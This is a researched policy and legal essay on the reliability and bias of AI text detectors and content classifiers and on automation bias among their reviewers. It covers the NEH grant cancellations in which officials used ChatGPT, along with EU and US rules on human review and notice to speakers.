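Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four open AI detectors on more than 200,000 human texts and AI rewrites of them, in 41 subgroups. All three work for the company that makes the writing assistant Grammarly. The results are hard to use because the paper doesn't make clear whether its precision and recall figures refer to human or AI text. If recall means the share of human texts that a detector accepted as human, all four detectors wrongly flagged a larger share of posts in African American English than in standard American English. On that reading, Desklib, the best-performing detector on essays, wrongly flagged about 65% of the standard English posts and 80% of the African American English posts, so it would be unsuitable for short posts in any dialect.

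On the same reading, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of English learners' essays and 15% of other pupils' essays. Stowe and colleagues found almost no difference for the same detector on an overlapping collection. The results may differ because Basu and colleagues used Desklib's default threshold, while Stowe and colleagues chose one to suit student essays. An agency could create or remove a gap between groups by changing the threshold.

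Content classifiers have a longer record of errors on dialect, and many of these errors start with the training labels. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that people labelling tweets were more likely to mark African American English as offensive, and that classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans. Labellers marked fewer tweets as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect each tweet was probably in. If the people who check a sample of flagged posts don't know the dialect, they will confirm the classifier's mistakes, and the measured false positive rate will be too low.

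Using a general language model as the classifier doesn't necessarily help. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard English and asked for judgements about the writers. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English, although the prompts didn't state anyone's race.

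Detectors have similar problems with languages that have little text for training and testing. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* traces detectors' failures on Kazakh mostly to causes that developers could fix, such as thresholds not calibrated on local human writing. The researchers also trained detectors on Kazakh, but these flagged short human texts and broke down when the researchers converted Kazakh from Cyrillic into Latin letters.

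Spoken Arabic dialects differ a lot, so a reviewer who knows one, or a classifier trained on one, may misread another. A review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR after the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. The company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it may have sent posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who did not know the dialect. An immigration officer who searches for support of Hamas would be screening the same language, and a mistake would have worse consequences for the speaker.

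### What a higher error rate does to one group

Suppose a university screens 1,000 essays by native speakers and 1,000 by non-native speakers. In each group, 10% of the essays are AI-written, and the detector catches 90% of those. It wrongly flags 1% of the native speakers' human-written essays and 10% of the non-native speakers'.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
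| Honest essays flagged | 9 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Precision | 91% | 50% |

Flags are right ten times out of eleven for native speakers but only half the time for non-native speakers. An instructor who sees only the word "flagged" will treat both groups alike. To be as sure about a flagged non-native speaker as about a flagged native speaker, the instructor would need other evidence that is ten times as likely if the student cheated as if they did not.

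An overall false positive rate can hide the gap between groups. If 5% of the honest essays come from non-native speakers, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's, the overall rate is 0.975%, which would satisfy a 1% policy cap.

Comparing precision between groups can also hide the disparity. If the base rate of AI use among non-native speakers were higher, at 30%, the precision of their flags would rise from 50% to 79%, but the honest ones would still face ten times the risk of honest native speakers. When base rates differ, an imperfect detector with the same detection rate for both groups can't equalise both precision and false positive rates. An agency therefore has to decide which to check, and comparing false positive rates is the check that protects innocent people.

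### Discrimination law in the United States

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids governments to discriminate intentionally, and an unequal error rate alone doesn't prove intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. had failed a verbal test far more often than white applicants, and the Supreme Court held that this was not enough to prove discrimination. Three years later, in a case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Court added that the state must have acted because of the harm to the group, not merely in spite of it. An agency that learns its detector wrongly flags one group more often, but keeps it because it is cheap, would probably win an equal protection lawsuit. Messages showing that officials chose the detector to catch more foreigners could change the result.

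Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. That includes nearly all private universities, so a Yale student could bring a claim of national-origin discrimination over an exam that GPTZero flagged. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held that private people can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Federal agencies had their own rules against unjustified unequal effects, but in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to stop giving priority to enforcing such rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own. Some states go further, including Illinois, where people can sue state and local bodies over criteria that have a discriminatory effect.

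Disability law also requires public bodies to make reasonable modifications to their procedures when a disabled person needs them to avoid discrimination, even if officials don't intend to discriminate. An autistic student could ask to explain an essay in person or to submit drafts, and the university would need a good reason to refuse.

Discrimination law does not protect formal writers, the group that worries Smirnov, because writing style is not a protected characteristic. They can still argue that the detector is too unreliable for people who write as they do. A non-native speaker can make the same argument without proving discrimination, since courts that apply due process consider how likely a procedure is to produce a mistake. An error rate ten times as high for writers like the accused student is good evidence of that likelihood.

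### Discrimination law in Europe

European law gives more weight to effects. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The directive covers education and social benefits. It does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality or list language as a protected ground, so a non-native speaker would have to connect the detector's errors to ethnic origin. The agency would then have to explain why it needed the detector when, for example, a short interview might have settled the matter with fewer wrong accusations.

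The European Convention on Human Rights lists language among the prohibited grounds of discrimination. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted statistics as evidence that the Czech school system was sending Roma children to special schools disproportionately often. The court did not require proof of intent and left the state to justify the difference. Test results for a detector could be used as evidence in the same way.

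British law can require a public authority to check software for bias before anyone has shown that it is biased. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. There was no clear evidence of such bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court said this did not release the police from their duty. A British agency that accepted a vendor's word that its text detector was unbiased would be in much the same position.

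### How an agency can test for a gap

An agency can measure false positives on old human texts as before, but separately for each group.

The hardest part is often knowing which group each writer belongs to. Du and Koga criticise treating an American university address as a sign of native English, because many researchers in the United States grew up speaking another language. Application forms that ask about first language are a better source than addresses or surnames. *Who Writes What* (2025) also found, in a study of 2,569 writers, that English level and whether a writer lived in an English-speaking environment consistently affected detectors' accuracy. Only 73 of the writers were native speakers, though, so its comparison with them rests on a small group.

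A gap at low error rates takes many texts to find. If p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' false positive rates, the number of texts needed from each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish a detector that wrongly flags 1% of one group's texts and 3% of another's from one that treats them equally, the agency needs about 765 texts from each group. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, it needs about 4,700. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. With fewer texts, "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. Testing many groups at once can produce false gaps, since some groups will differ by chance. Stowe and colleagues made 64 comparisons, so they accepted a result only if its probability of arising by chance was below 1% divided by 64.

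The agency should also compare groups by how often their members are wrongly flagged, rather than by how often they avoid a flag. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law treats a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. In the university example, 90% of honest non-native speakers and 99% of honest native speakers avoid a flag. The ratio of those rates is 91%, which satisfies the rule, although the non-native speakers are ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

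Texts written with permitted AI translation or editing are especially important in this test because English learners are likely to rely on such help more. For a content classifier, the labelled sample has to cover each dialect, and the labellers have to speak it. The agency should also record whose speech staff chose to scan and whose flags they later withdrew, because even a fair detector can lead to unfair treatment if staff choose unfairly whose speech to scan.

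In the United States, a public body that sorts people by race or national origin, even to help them, faces the strictest judicial review, so correcting a gap with a separate threshold for each group is legally risky. A stricter threshold for everyone is safer. Suppose it cuts the university's false positive rates to 0.1% for native speakers and 1% for non-native speakers, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 70%. Precision for non-native speakers then rises from 50% to 89%, but the university misses 20 more AI-written essays per 1,000 in each group. Retraining or recalibrating the detector is less predictable. In Smirnov's tests, calibrating a detector on the formal essays it had flagged too often cut their false positive rate from 68% to 42%, but such adjustments could raise another group's rate to as much as 80%. The agency therefore has to test every group again after each change.

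## Reviewing a flag before acting on it

However well an agency has tested its detector, an official still has to decide what to do when it flags someone's speech. The official can use the flag to choose what to read first, ask the speaker about it, open an inquiry, temporarily restrict the speaker, or punish them. A mistake does the speaker more harm at each successive step, so each step requires stronger evidence.

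### Five responses to a flag

| Response | What a wrong flag costs the speaker | What the official needs besides the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rank items for reading | Little, if a person reads the item next | A test of the detector on similar speech |
| Ask the speaker | Time and worry | A reader who has seen the whole item and has a question that only the speaker can answer |
| Open an inquiry | A search of records, interviews with colleagues | At least one suspicious fact that doesn't come from the wording |
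| Restrict for a time | Lost income, access or audience while the case runs | Corroboration that makes a violation more likely than not, a danger that can't wait, and an end date |
| Punish | A degree, a grant, a visa or their liberty | Proof of every legal element that would be enough without the flag |

When an agency ranks items from most to least suspicious, nobody may ever read those at the bottom, and a reviewer who knows the order will expect guilt at the top. The agency can reduce both problems by mixing in a random sample of unflagged items without marking them.

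Asking the speaker does little harm when the question is who or what wrote the text. A scientist who gets a polite request for dated notes spends an afternoon finding them. Asking does more harm when the question is what the text means, because a government letter asking what somebody meant by a post about Gaza can sound like a warning, and many people would stop posting. The official should therefore read a flagged post in context first, which will often be enough to close the matter. If the official does ask and the speaker does not reply, the official should not treat the silence as evidence that the flag was right.

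A temporary restriction may need more evidence than it seems to. In the earlier example, where one post in a thousand is a threat, corroborating evidence has to be about 11 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not, just to make the flag as likely to be right as wrong.

Before punishing anyone, the official can ask whether the other evidence would justify the decision without the flag. That evidence needs some scepticism too, because investigators who search the records of enough flagged people will find something odd about many of them. They should ask how often the same search would turn up the same thing about an innocent person. The Colombian court that rejected a filing because of a detector's score skipped this review.

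### Why reviewers defer to the machine

Reviewing a flag assumes that the reviewer can disagree with the detector. Automation bias makes that harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It can lead a reviewer to confirm a wrong flag, or to miss a real threat because the detector did not flag it.

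Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In 12 of 40 cases, the researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which builds on that experiment, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The right and wrong suggestions went with different mammograms, so harder cases may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of a drop this large.

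Whether advice comes from a person or an AI may matter less than whether it is accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. So a second official who reads the post only after seeing that the first confirmed the flag may be no better protected against error than the first.

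In a randomised experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many review systems make dismissing a flag more work than confirming it, requiring a form to dismiss it but only one click to confirm it.

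Suppose reviewers check the 1,890 flags from the earlier worked example, of which 900 are right and 990 are wrong, and they confirm all the right ones. The reviewers improve precision only as far as they catch wrong flags:

| Share of wrong flags the reviewers catch | Wrong flags left | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990 | 48% |
| 19.8%, the inexperienced radiologists' rate | 794 | 53% |
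| 45.5%, the very experienced radiologists' rate | 540 | 63% |
| 95% | about 50 | 95% |

Reading posts differs from reading mammograms, so officials may do better or worse. But the statement "a human checks every flag" could be true for every row of the table.

### What makes reviewers more independent

A reviewer could read the post, write down whether it breaks the rule and why, and only then see the detector's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether language models rely too heavily on software tools, summarises earlier research which found that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The method works best when reviewers also receive unflagged posts, since otherwise they know that every post was flagged.

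Explanations from the detector are a less reliable remedy. The same summary reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. They can therefore help when a content classifier points to one sentence in a forty-page document. But a reviewer can't confirm from the text alone that a machine wrote it, so a provenance detector that highlights suspicious passages probably just makes the accusation look stronger.

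The evidence that time pressure causes automation bias is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI. Time still matters, because an officer who clears 400 flags in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read a post but not the thread around it.

An agency can measure its reviewers' automation bias by how often wrong output from the system leads them to reverse a judgement they had already got right, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* takes from earlier work. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, instead measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendation. That is easy to count, but it includes people who agree with good advice, which isn't bias.

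*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and its design could be used to measure how often reviewers abandon correct judgements after seeing a false flag. Participants classified an aircraft, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst that was right or wrong at random, and could then revise their answer. An agency could do the same with old posts that it knows to be harmless. If a reviewer correctly clears 90 of 100 posts and then changes 27 of those answers after seeing false flags, the reviewer has reversed 30% of their correct judgements.

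### Signs of a real review

Outsiders judging a decision will rarely have such a test. They can ask what the reviewer read, how long the review took, whether the reviewer had the power to drop the case, and how often reviewers dropped cases.

An agency can use its own figures on a detector's precision, the share of flags that are correct, to estimate roughly how often reviewers should overrule it. At a precision of 48%, good reviewers should overrule about half of the flags. Reviewers who overrule only 5% catch at most about a tenth of the mistakes. A low overrule rate is not a concern if the detector is very precise. The regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg can't make this comparison because it doesn't count confirmed KIVI flags.

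Authority is harder to see on paper. An official may sign every decision and still have no say in any of them.

### How officials used ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants

In early April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research, archives and museum programmes. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued, and on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for them. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* draws on internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it documents the use of a content classifier in unusual detail.

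NEH applications normally pass through a panel of experts, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of grants being cancelled, in cases where the recipient had broken the terms.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated existing grants high, medium, low or "not applicable" by their connection to DEI and similar subjects. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from DOGE, the cost-cutting unit in the President's office. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting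 pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then turned to the grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted each short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read any of the applications.

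People who knew the programmes had cleared these grants, and Fox then used a chatbot to look for grounds to reverse their decisions. The words "at all" in effect set a very low threshold, since almost any project about people has some connection to diversity or inclusion.

ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum because its new exhibit would be "inclusive", and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany because the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of that period. It also said yes to an edition of ancient Roman laws and to recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It said yes to discussions about Chinese American veterans but no to a programme for veterans in West Texas, explaining that the second "focuses on veterans".

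Fox copied the answers alongside the staff ratings in the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to cancel. About 1,477 grants ended up on the cancellation lists, and officials spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McMahon found that 1,057 grants were cancelled solely because someone had marked them as DEI. Officials cancelled the others because they dated from the Biden administration.

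Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, held the legal authority over the grants, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons for cancelling them. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a grant when the stated reason showed no DEI component, but that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom, a signature McMahon called "a fig leaf", and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

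The list averaged about 98 grants for each of the 15 working days from the first meeting on 12 March to McDonald's email. Two people could read that many one-paragraph summaries in a day, but not that many applications.

### What the judge decided, and what she did not

The government argued that ChatGPT, not officials, had done any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, reasoning that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared this to a lawyer who files citations invented by a chatbot and can't blame the chatbot for them. Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediary step, but the government could not name one case in which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed and kept the grant. McMahon wrote that such classifications, once officials adopt them, are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

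She ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because they punished grantees for views that officials associated with DEI, and for a perceived link to the previous administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to pick grants. And Congress had not given DOGE the power to cancel NEH grants.

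None of these is a ruling on procedural due process. McMahon used the Fifth Amendment's due process clause to condemn discrimination, because the equal protection rule that binds the federal government comes from that clause. The Authors Guild complains that grantees had no individual review, no notice and no chance to appeal. McMahon did not decide the claim closest to that complaint, which was that the agency had acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act. The case is therefore weak authority for the idea that the US Constitution requires a human to check each flag.

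The cancellations would have violated the First Amendment even if the classifier had been more accurate or careful reviewers had applied the same test. McMahon thought many of ChatGPT's answers absurd, but she held that it did not matter whether a label was correct, because officials had cancelled grants for expressing a disfavoured viewpoint.

The equal protection ruling shows that a chatbot's written reasons can give plaintiffs much more evidence than a detector's score alone. Plaintiffs usually struggle to prove the intent that such a claim requires. Here ChatGPT's output included reasons, and for hundreds of projects the reason was that the project concerned Black people, women, Jews or another group. Asked about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, Fox agreed with ChatGPT's label because the film was "focused on a singular race".

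Even so, that evidence came out slowly. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, with no mention of ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more only after the judge ordered a proper search.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and barred it from giving them any effect. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The American Council of Learned Societies has a separate appeal, which concerns closed NEH offices and programmes rather than the flags (ACLS (2026)).

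The government could win its appeal without defending the use of ChatGPT. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some challenges to cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. McMahon held that those orders do not cover constitutional claims like these, but a higher court may disagree. The finding that DOGE lacked authority would also do little to help a speaker if the official Congress had put in charge cancelled the grant based on the same flags.

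### Human review in European law

European law addresses how flags are reviewed. Under a 2016 EU directive, governments run airline passengers' data through automated checks, comparing them with police databases and profiles of suspicious travel. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU Court of Justice considered whether this violated the right to privacy. The Court noted that when staff individually checked the people the system had flagged in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were wrong matches.

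The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly, and it relied heavily on human review. Staff must check each match by non-automated means before any authority takes a measure against the passenger. Governments must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, so that two reviewers would treat the same match alike, and must keep records that allow someone to check the reviews later. If a reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, authorities should prefer the reviewer's. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because nobody may be able to explain why such a system picked a particular person.

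The judgment concerns travel data, so a court would have to extend it by analogy to a detector that scores speech. But the figures are a useful comparison. The passenger-data staff rejected at least 83% of the matches, while Fox could not identify any ChatGPT answer he had overruled.

Outside policing, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply when the processing uses sensitive data such as political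 opinions, as many content classifiers do. The GDPR covers written work too, since the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers are personal data.

A ban on "solely" automated decisions seems easy to evade, because an agency can have somebody press a button. To prevent this, guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

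The Court of Justice closed another gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how the bureau had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant would lack protection, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated and the bureau would not be responsible for the refusal.

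A European university or ministry that buys scores from a detector company and nearly always follows them is in a similar position to the bank. The company's score may then count as the decision, even though an official signs the letter. McMahon reached a comparable result by different reasoning, treating the tool's output as the act of the officials who adopted it.

A parallel directive, not Article 22, governs police work. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they harm the person, unless a law allows them and provides at least a right to human intervention. A national parliament could therefore permit automated measures against speakers, though it would still have to respect freedom of expression.

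### The US budget office's rules for high-impact AI

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but federal agencies have instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. OMB's memo M-25-21 is dated 3 April 2025, the last day DOGE was sending out the NEH notices. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A detector would seem to qualify if its flag causes someone to lose a grant or a visa.

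Agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its likely effects in writing, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system. Fox's exercise would have failed nearly all of them, including the requirement to test before use.

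The memo leaves agencies considerable discretion. Each one decides which of its systems are high-impact, and an agency that calls a flag an "intermediary step", as Fox did, may conclude that the flag is not a principal basis for any decision or action. The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and small pilot projects can be exempt. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and it gives a speaker no right to sue if an agency ignores it.

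Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well they have done so, because the main public evidence is each agency's own inventory of its AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory listed a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact and in use, although the department's immigration enforcement agency had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring plan. The department published the inventory before the deadline, but officers were already using the app on people.

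An inventory also depends on officials knowing what their colleagues do. Fox needed no contract, budget or approval to paste grant descriptions into ChatGPT, and the NEH's acting chairman could not have reported a system that nobody had told him about. To find such uses, an agency would have to ask how each case that led to a decision against a speaker first came to anyone's attention, and record the answer in the file.

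## Notice and a hearing for the speaker

A record that a case began with a detector helps the speaker only if they see it. In the United States, a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) determines how much notice and what sort of hearing the state owes. George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when officials concluded from medical reports that he could work again. They invited him to reply in writing, stopped the payments and offered a full hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court held that this procedure satisfied due process.

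The Court weighed what the person stood to lose, the government's interest in avoiding cost and delay, and the risk that the procedure would produce a wrong decision. It also asked how much an extra safeguard, such as an interview, would reduce that risk. The test applies only when the state takes away liberty or property, and property includes benefits a person already has a legal right to. Someone who holds a grant may have such a right, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't.

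### Precision as the risk of error

If an agency acts directly on flags, the risk of a wrong decision is one minus the detector's precision. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, precision was 48%, so the risk was 52%.

An extra safeguard is worth having, roughly, when

cost per flag < (1 − precision) × share of mistakes it prevents × loss to an innocent speaker

Suppose an interview costs $200 and prevents 80% of mistakes, and a wrongful punishment costs a student $20,000. If 48% of the detector's flags are correct, the interview saves innocent students an average of $8,320 per flag. If 99% are correct, it saves $160, slightly less than the interview costs. If the punishment is only a $100 fine, the interview saves about $42 per flag even at 48%. Judges don't calculate like this, money is a poor measure of a week in jail, and the formula leaves out guilty people who talk their way out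 of punishment. But it shows that a good detector doesn't remove the need for a hearing when the loss is large. Even at 99%, the interview would save an average of $800 per flag, four times its cost, if the student could lose a $100,000 degree.

In *Mathews*, the measured error rate depended heavily on which decisions the parties counted. Hearings had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court said that bare statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair. An agency that defends its detector by citing how few flags it has withdrawn is using the equivalent of the lower figure, which counts everyone who never appealed as correctly flagged.

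The Court also said that procedures should suit the general run of cases rather than rare exceptions. That can hurt a minority for whom the detector makes errors more often. In the earlier university example, precision was 91% for native speakers and 50% for non-native speakers, but a court that looked only at the combined figure would see 65%. A non-native speaker should therefore present the error rate for non-native speakers at the hearing.

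Eldridge lost partly because his case rested on medical reports, which officials could assess on paper. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required an in-person hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because the recipients were destitute and the decisions often depended on whether someone was telling the truth. Most AI flags are closer to *Goldberg* in this respect, because it is hard to judge whether a student wrote an essay, or what a man meant by "Friday", without talking to them.

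The government's interest is strongest when a flag suggests danger. In a real emergency, officials can act first if a hearing follows promptly, but a suspicious essay or grant application is rarely an emergency.

### Stricter rules for speech

Cost matters less when the state wants to suppress speech. Maryland used to require cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Under Maryland's system, the exhibitor had to go to court to challenge a ban and could not show the film in the meantime, and judges had no deadline to rule. In the only reported challenge, the first ruling had taken four months and the appeal six.

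Since *Freedman*, a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court within a short, fixed time and prove that the law doesn't protect it. Any ban before the ruling must be brief, and the ruling must come promptly. The Court reasoned that censors, whose job is to censor, are likely to be less sympathetic to free expression than judges.

An agency that wanted to block the 1,890 flagged posts in the earlier example would have to take each one to a judge. It would probably not bother with the 990 harmless ones, since it would lose, so the rule helps against false positives even when no speaker fights back. In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), the Court also held that officials can't seize a bookshop's stock on probable cause alone before a hearing has decided whether the books are illegal. A flag with 48% precision might well amount to probable cause, so it might justify a search but not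 a shutdown.

The Court later held that *Freedman* doesn't apply to permit rules that ignore content, such as those for large events in parks. A rule enforced with a content classifier plainly depends on content, but it is less clear whether a ban on all machine-made text, whatever its message, does. *Freedman* also concerns orders that stop speech, not punishments for past speech, such as losing a job or a visa.

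*Speiser v. Randall* (1958) applies whether the government punishes speech or denies a benefit because of it. California gave veterans a tax exemption if they swore that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. Lawrence Speiser refused. The state's procedure required the taxpayer to prove that he had not engaged in such advocacy. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process, because whoever carries the burden of proof loses when the facts are in doubt. People who know this will avoid saying some lawful things.

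Suppose half of the 990 people with harmless posts can prove that they meant no threat, perhaps because a friend remembers that the post was a joke. If speakers must prove their innocence, the other 495 lose. If the agency must prove its case, those 495 people win unless the agency has other evidence against them. Under *Speiser*, officials can still ask for an explanation, but a missing or unconvincing one doesn't prove that the speaker meant a threat.

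### What a useful notice contains

The following table lists what a notice should include and how each item helps the speaker to answer.

| Contents | What the speaker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact item as scanned | Show that someone else wrote it, supply the context, or point out stray text that changed the score |
| The rule, and the part of it that the flag is meant to prove | Argue that even a correct flag doesn't show a violation |
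| The detector, its version and its settings | Look up independent tests or run the program again |
| The score and the threshold | See how close the case was |
| Error rates on similar speech, and the share of items flagged | Estimate how often such flags are wrong |
| The other evidence, and who reviewed it | Answer it, and check whether the reviewer read the whole item |
| How to reply, by when, and who will decide | Prepare, and object to a decision-maker who has already taken a side |

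For example, a grant officer might tell an applicant that a named detector scored section two of her proposal at 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80. The officer would explain that the same version of the detector wrongly flagged 6 of 2,000 old proposals (0.3%) in the agency's own test. This year it flagged 40 of 800 (5%), so up to about 6% of the flags are probably wrong. The officer would add that a named reviewer could not find two of the papers the applicant cites. The applicant would have three weeks to reply, and the officer would tell her that dated notes would help.

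She could respond to this notice by explaining that she used a chatbot to polish the English, which the rules allow, and sending links to the two papers. If the notice had given only the score, she would have spent the three weeks trying to prove that she can write, and the missing papers would never have come up. Similar problems arise in university hearings.

For most essays and applications, a half-hour hearing with someone who hasn't already decided the case is probably enough. The hearing needs to come before the measure takes effect, unless there is real danger, because a student who wins an appeal in June can't take the exam she missed in May.

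### Reasons for secrecy, and partial remedies

Agencies keep detectors secret partly to stop people evading them, which is why KIVI's operators don't publish their keyword lists. People might be able to reconstruct a list from a thousand notices, though a single notice reveals little. This argument for secrecy is weaker for commercial text detectors, because anyone can buy a subscription and rewrite a text until it passes. It hardly applies to error rates, because knowing that a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts doesn't help anyone hide a threat.

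Security is a better reason for withholding evidence. If a flag led investigators to an informant, disclosing the full file could get the informant killed. Courts have found ways to disclose part of a file. In *Ralls* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a navy site, and the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have disclosed more of its case to an Oregon charity, perhaps through an unclassified summary or a lawyer with security clearance. The European Court of Human Rights allowed Britain to use security-cleared advocates in detention cases, but only if the detainees knew enough of the allegations to instruct them.

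Detector companies also claim trade secrets, but a speaker rarely needs the source code. The version, the error rates and a chance to run the program on their own older writing would be more useful, and none of these reveals how the program works. If an expert does need to examine the code, a judge can order the expert to keep the details confidential.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on trade secrets and automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk. The Court held that the GDPR gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. The explanation must be understandable to them, so a mathematical formula isn't enough. It may be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed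 the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. National law can't automatically put trade secrets first.

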